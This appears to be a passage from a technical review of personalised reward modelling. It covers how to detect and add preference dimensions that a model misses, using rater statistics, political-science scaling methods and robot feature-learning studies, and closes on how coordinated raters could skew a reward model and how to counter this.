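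The proof by Sun and colleagues covers only a one-layer model that averages a person's choices and converts the average into a reward with a fixed linear rule. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible. If responses differ by one unit of a single quality, the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, is 0.46 for a person who gives that quality a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a person who gives it a weight of 4. A linear rule that gives the correct weight for the first person therefore gives about 2.1 for the second, instead of 4. An ordinary logistic regression on the second person's choices would recover the correct weight with enough data.

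The unfamiliar people also differed only in how they weighted features available to the models. The experiment therefore tests new positions in a known space. Unfamiliar people who cared about a feature outside that space would be harder to model.

### Tests on preferences that change

Research on changing preferences has a similar gap, since most of it studies how people move along dimensions that the model already has. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) simulated sudden and gradual changes in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, partly by switching the reward model that labelled the training data. Standard methods treat the outdated labels as noise and give them as much weight as recent ones. Suppose people chose A over B 80% of the time in the oldest 70% of a dataset, but only 20% of the time in the rest. A wins 62% of all the comparisons, so the model still favours A, even though people now prefer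 B. Methods that gave older data less weight performed significantly better than standard methods after a change, and about as well when preferences stayed the same.

*PEARL* (2026) simulates a complete reversal of some users' preferences, so that their highest-rated options become their lowest-rated. In one test, the reversal took place over three rounds of training. By the tenth round, a method that had explored more during the change led a greedy baseline by 3.6 points. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised summaries of reviews, gradually moves a simulated user's interest from one known aspect of a product to another. The model's estimates lagged behind the change, and a version that selected evidence by a fixed rule recovered less well than one that included some randomness. In both studies, a model could represent the new preference by changing its existing estimates.

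Even in this easier case, the system needs feedback after the change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that without it, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In the proof's example, one of two actions is correct until a switch at a random time, and then the other is correct. Any fixed plan will be wrong at least about a quarter of the time. If a system corrects itself after its first mistake following each switch, its mistakes grow only in proportion to the number of switches. But this guarantee assumes that the system can represent the new preference.

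A user might instead state a new preference in the prompt, but existing reward models often fail to act on it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on requests that each called for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Language models wrote four responses to each question, varying familiar qualities of style such as formality and technicality. The best reward model chose the better-suited response in 70% of pairs, and ranked the best of the four first only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

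## How can a new dimension be detected and added to the model?

Raters who care about something a model leaves out often make consistent choices that the model cannot predict. A developer can detect this pattern only by recording who made each choice and asking each person more than once. The developer can then add the missing dimension in several ways, but most make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Statistics cannot determine whether the dimension should affect the reward.

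### A split that averages hide

Suppose raters repeatedly choose between a religious reply and a secular one. At first nobody has a preference, so everyone picks the religious reply half the time. Later, half the raters pick it with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. The religious reply's overall share is still 50%. Two different raters still agree half the time on average, so the usual measure of agreement between raters doesn't change either.

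But each rater's own choices now match more often. If a rater judges two such pairs, the chance of making the same kind of choice both times is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

This is the same for both groups, and it was 0.5 before the split. With n raters, the observed share of matches has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To be significant at the 5% level, the share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true share must be another 0.84 standard errors away. The number of raters needed is therefore

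n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.08)² ≈ 306

This is the simplest case of Ge and colleagues' result that a second comparison per rater reveals how widely tastes vary. More comparisons per rater greatly reduce the number of raters needed. With five each, about 40 raters are enough, because five choices can be paired in ten ways.

The comparisons should use different prompts, so that a match doesn't just reflect a liking for one particular reply. The analyst also has to account for how often raters pick the religious reply overall. If every rater picks it 60% of the time, two choices match 52% of the time even though the raters don't differ.

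This version of the test requires knowing which quality to look for. An analyst who doesn't know can show raters some of the same pairs again after a delay. A rater who picks the religious reply 88% of the time makes the same choice twice about 79% of the time. If the model predicts only half of this person's choices, it is missing a stable preference. That preference could still be an isolated opinion, like the American voters' views on marijuana, rather than a dimension that helps to predict other choices.

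### Does another axis improve prediction?

The standard test is to fit the model with and without an extra axis and compare the two on held-out choices. Accuracy on the training data is not a reliable test, because extra parameters almost always improve it. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of held-out ones. Their own method predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. They held out whole conversation turns, because splitting related pairs from the same choice across the training and test data would make the test too easy.

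An axis's share of the variance is also a poor guide to whether the axis improves prediction. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the Community Notes ratings, a model with two axes still divided the variance about equally between them, although neither axis could predict anything. With three axes and the real ratings, the shares were 36%, 33% and 31%, even though the third axis barely improved prediction. The shares describe how the model divides the variation it has fitted, including any noise.

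Some statistical methods, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), estimate the number of dimensions directly. BIC favors an extra dimension only if the improvement in fit exceeds a penalty for the added parameters. This can be far too strict for a reward model. Suppose 1,000 raters make 50 comparisons each, and a new axis needs one weight per rater plus a direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The log-likelihood must then rise by about 5.4 for each of 5,096 parameters, or 27,600 in total. Even a perfect model's log-likelihood would be only about 34,700 higher than that of random guessing. Penalizing large weights reduces the effective number of parameters, so counting them all sets the threshold too high.

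Bayesian models can instead start with many possible dimensions and shrink the weights on each towards zero, so that only dimensions with enough support in the data keep large weights. The number of dimensions that remain depends partly on how strongly the model shrinks the weights.

*Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) describes research that applied factor analysis to roll calls and usually found at least five dimensions, whereas Poole and Rosenthal found that one or two were enough. These findings are partly compatible, because with thousands of votes a test can detect a dimension that hardly improves prediction. Factor analysis of this kind also assumes that the chance of a yea changes linearly with a member's position. The chance actually changes sharply near the cutting line, and extra factors can compensate for this mismatch.

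### One line that looks like two

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain a related false alarm, in which a single dimension can look like more than one. They calculated how often each pair of 401 members of the US House disagreed across 669 roll calls in 2005. Because small distances are the most informative, they compressed the large ones by replacing each distance d with 1 − e^−d. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. They prove that legislators spaced evenly along a single line would produce this kind of curve.

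For example, three legislators might have positions 0, 0.5 and 1 on a single dimension. After compression, each neighbouring pair is 0.39 apart, but the two at the ends are 0.63 apart, less than the 0.78 needed for all three to fit on a line. The map therefore bends and appears to need a second dimension, but the second coordinate adds no information because it depends entirely on the first.

Principal component analysis of the votes produced a similar picture. An analyst who finds a second axis should therefore check whether a curve based on the first axis predicts it. In the Community Notes data, such a curve and raters' leniency together explained less than a tenth of the second axis.

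### Tests on new topics, errors and groups

If an axis reflects a lasting difference between people, positions estimated from some topics should help predict choices on others, as they did for Community Notes ratings about COVID and Ukraine. But Andreou and Sirivianos point out that leniency would carry over between topics too. A habit of choosing whichever reply appears first would also carry over, though a developer can rule this out by randomising the order of replies and including a term for order in the model. An axis that doesn't predict choices on other topics could still reflect a lasting difference, because a disagreement about religious tone, for example, might matter only in conversations about grief.

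The model's errors can provide further evidence of a missing dimension. Poole and Rosenthal expected most misclassified senators to be close to the cutting line, where either vote is almost equally likely, and found them there. Errors far from the line are stronger evidence, especially if those misclassified have something in common, as southern Democrats did on civil rights. An analyst can look for similar patterns among raters by subtracting the predicted probability from each choice and sorting the remainders by prompt and by rater. Someone who tries 100 ways of sorting can expect about five patterns to be significant at the 5% level by chance, so any pattern needs confirming on new data.

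Questions can also mean different things to different groups, which test designers call differential item functioning. Suppose raters in two countries have the same estimated position on directness, but 70% in one country choose a reply that contradicts an elder, compared with 40% in the other. A poor translation may explain the gap if it occurs with a single reply, but if it occurs with many such replies on different subjects, deference to elders is a plausible new dimension. The analyst should estimate the raters' positions from other questions, since the suspect ones could distort the comparison.

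### Recognising input that fits no known feature

Robotics researchers have built a test for missing features into the learning process. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns from people who guide it through a task. The robot calculates the cost of a path as a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to a laptop. It assumes that a person demonstrates a path with probability proportional to

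e^(−β × cost of the path)

When β is zero, the person moves at random, and when β is large, the person nearly always takes the path with the highest reward. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, none of the known features explains what the person did.

In a test of this, 12 people moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, β was low.

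The robot had trouble in two other cases. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently learned the wrong preference. In the second, people trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, but combining all 12 demonstrations revealed the preference.

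In a second study, 12 participants corrected a robot by pushing it. When the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, it did significantly better if it discounted pushes that its features explained poorly than if it learned from every push. When it had the feature, both methods did about equally well. Discounting a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from it, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

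In a linear reward model, the overall size of a rater's weights plays the role of β. Weights near zero can describe a careless rater or a careful one who judges by a quality the model lacks. Repeating the same comparisons can distinguish the two, because only the careful rater answers consistently. Bobu and colleagues warn that a slight misfit can look like noise, particularly when the model is flexible enough to explain almost any single input. It may take many varied inputs to show that the model can't explain them all together.

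### Questions that could reveal a missing dimension

Methods that choose informative questions can make a missing dimension harder to find. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, sample many plausible reward models and ask about the pair whose answer should best distinguish between them. But if none of the sampled models has an axis for tone, they all predict a 50:50 choice between replies that differ only in tone, so the expected information gain is zero and the method would never select that pair. Developers therefore need to include some comparisons that are uninformative under the current model.

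*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that people's demonstrations leave unclear. A feature that people care about and control consistently varies little between demonstrations, so when a feature varies widely, the robot says in plain language that it is unsure about it and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs preference comparisons at such features, but assumes a list of candidate features already exists. Neither approach can find a feature that isn't on the list, though raters' written explanations of their choices could suggest new ones.

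### Five ways to change the model

| Change | Data needed | Are old and new scores comparable? | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refit everything | Old and new comparisons with rater identifiers | Only after aligning the two models | Old data swamp a small new disagreement |
| Add a component and keep the old ones | Examples of the new quality, then several comparisons per rater | Yes, for the old components | Old weights still contain effects of the new quality |
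| Fit a model for each topic | Many comparisons per rater on each topic | Not across topics, unless they share raters or questions | A topic divides people in two ways, or has too little data |
| Let positions depend on the prompt | Each rater's choices on many kinds of prompt | Only for the same prompt | People who agreed on old prompts split on a new one |
| Adapt from examples in context | Varied people in training, then a few examples from each new person | Only with the same examples | The shared features omit what the person cares about |

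Refitting the whole model lets all the axes adjust, but they can also rotate, especially if two are almost equally strong. A rater's weights may then change even though the predicted choices do not. Also, if a developer adds 2,000 comparisons about tone to 100,000 older ones, the new data have little influence unless the developer gives them extra weight.

Keeping the old components avoids the rotation. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots. When the robot's existing features cannot account for a person's correction, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away. Every earlier point on the trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace with 39 points yields 741 ordered pairs. A small neural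 network learns the feature from these pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the robot uses the original correction to adjust that weight.

In three tasks where the robot lacked one relevant feature, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than learning from complete demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught features in a simulator with ten traces each. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. But the researchers had told them which feature to teach. They acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching several features one at a time. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*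 (2026) lets people teach by moving objects as well.

For a language model, a person could rank five versions of a reply from most to least religious, which would give ten ordered pairs. The versions must differ in little else. It also matters who writes them, because Eldagla and colleagues found that the direction they measured for a concept depended heavily on which language model had written the text.

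The old weights also need refitting, even if the old components stay the same. In the earlier example of detail and sourcing, raters' true weights were 1 and 0.5, but a model without sourcing gave detail a weight of 1.4. If the developer adds sourcing and leaves detail at 1.4, the best-fitting weight on sourcing is

0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18

The model would still give too much weight to detail and would now give too little to sourcing. Refitting both weights on enough examples in which detail and sourcing differ recovers 1 and 0.5.

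Separate topic models suit disagreements that occur only on certain subjects. Their cost is data, since 50 comparisons spread over ten topics leave five for each. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) offers a compromise for legislatures. In the basic model, the chance of a yes vote rises with

lawmaker's position × bill's polarity + bill's popularity

The adjusted model keeps one underlying scale for all issues but adds a shift to the lawmaker's position for each issue. For example, a lawmaker at 0.5 whose shift on farming is −0.8 votes on farm bills as if their position were −0.3.

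PAL's second form makes ideal points depend on the prompt through a function that all raters share. This needs less data than learning separate shifts for each person, but two raters with the same weights have the same ideal point on every prompt. If they disagree for the first time about religious replies to grief, the model can only fit the disagreement by giving them different weights, which also changes its predictions for them on other subjects. An additional component would let them differ on religion alone.

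Adapting in context, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, requires no retraining but still relies on the features the model already has.

### Linking old positions to new ones

Suppose a rater's position was 0.6 last year and is 1 after a refit. The rater or the scale may have changed. Anchor questions, which a developer repeats unchanged in both rounds, help to tell which.

On a single axis, two anchors are enough in principle. Suppose the old model puts their cutting points at 0.2 and 0.8, and the new one puts them at −1 and 2. If the questions still mean the same thing, then

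new position = 5 × old position − 2

A rater at 1 on the new scale is therefore at 0.6 on the old one and hasn't moved. A third anchor provides a check. If its old cutting point was 0.5, the new one should also be 0.5. A value of 1.5 would suggest that the question had changed meaning and should no longer serve as an anchor. Two axes require at least three anchor points that don't all lie on one line. Estimates are noisy, so real projects need many more.

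Scaling legislatures over time presents the same problem. Poole and Rosenthal link Congresses through members who served in several of them, assuming each member's position stayed constant or moved steadily. A sudden change of mind would violate this assumption. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead use the content of the UN's agenda to make countries' positions comparable from 1946 to 2012. When the General Assembly votes on nearly the same resolution in different years, the analyst can keep the resolution fixed and let the countries' positions change, provided the resolution's meaning has stayed the same.

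A developer can use both kinds of link by giving the same questions to returning raters and new recruits. If the returning raters answer differently than before, their preferences may have changed. If only the recruits' answers differ, the pool of raters has changed.

Anchors cannot link dimensions along which they do not vary. A set of anchors that varies only in length and formality provides no earlier measurement of religious tone, so it's worth including some differences that current raters seem not to care about. If people later divide over one of them, the developer will have a record of how they answered before.

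### Which disagreements should count?

*A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (2018) looks for a second dimension that is "stable, important, and interpretable". Researchers can test stability and gather evidence about interpretation, but importance depends partly on what the model is for. Among AI raters, for example, three axes could improve held-out prediction by the same amount even though one reflects a taste for religious replies, another a tolerance for false medical claims, and the third an enjoyment of insults aimed at a minority.

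A developer can model a disagreement without rewarding it. For example, a developer can include an axis for tolerance of false claims to avoid distorting the other weights, and then favour accurate answers regardless of the raters' average position on that axis. Community Notes similarly estimates raters' viewpoints to discount one-sided approval.

At present, a company's staff usually choose the prompts, recruit the raters and decide how much accuracy must improve to justify another axis, often without treating these as decisions. For matters of personal style, they could leave the choice to each user. For rules that affect other people, they could publish the evidence about a proposed dimension and consult a representative panel that includes people the change would affect. Someone would still have to choose the panel and word the question, but outsiders could see and challenge those choices.

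Small groups barely affect average accuracy, as with farm votes in Congress, and the two-comparison test is little help in finding them. If 2% of raters choose a religious reply 88% of the time and everyone else is indifferent, a developer would need about 61,000 raters from the general pool to detect the difference with this test. A developer who suspected the difference and recruited from the group would need only about 14 people making one comparison each. Developers can therefore find small groups much more easily by talking to communities and recruiting from them than by searching pooled data for another axis.

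A small group can also create an axis deliberately. If 50 organised raters make 500 comparisons each and always favour replies that praise a certain company, they supply 25,000 comparisons, while 1,000 ordinary raters who make 20 each supply only 20,000. The resulting axis would predict held-out choices and carry over between topics, so it would pass the main statistical tests. The risk is realistic on open platforms. On Community Notes, the most active 1% of raters supplied 23% of the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups changed which notes appeared.

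Giving every rater equal influence would reduce the organised group's share from 56% to about 5%, unless its members opened more accounts. The developer could also check whether the axis appears among people recruited separately, although a small new sample may miss a genuine minority. Members of a genuine minority may have joined together and answer alike, so deleting raters because their choices are too similar could remove the people whose preferences the model was missing. Before deleting raters, the developer should check whether the raters are separate people and whether others from the community they claim to represent make the same choices.
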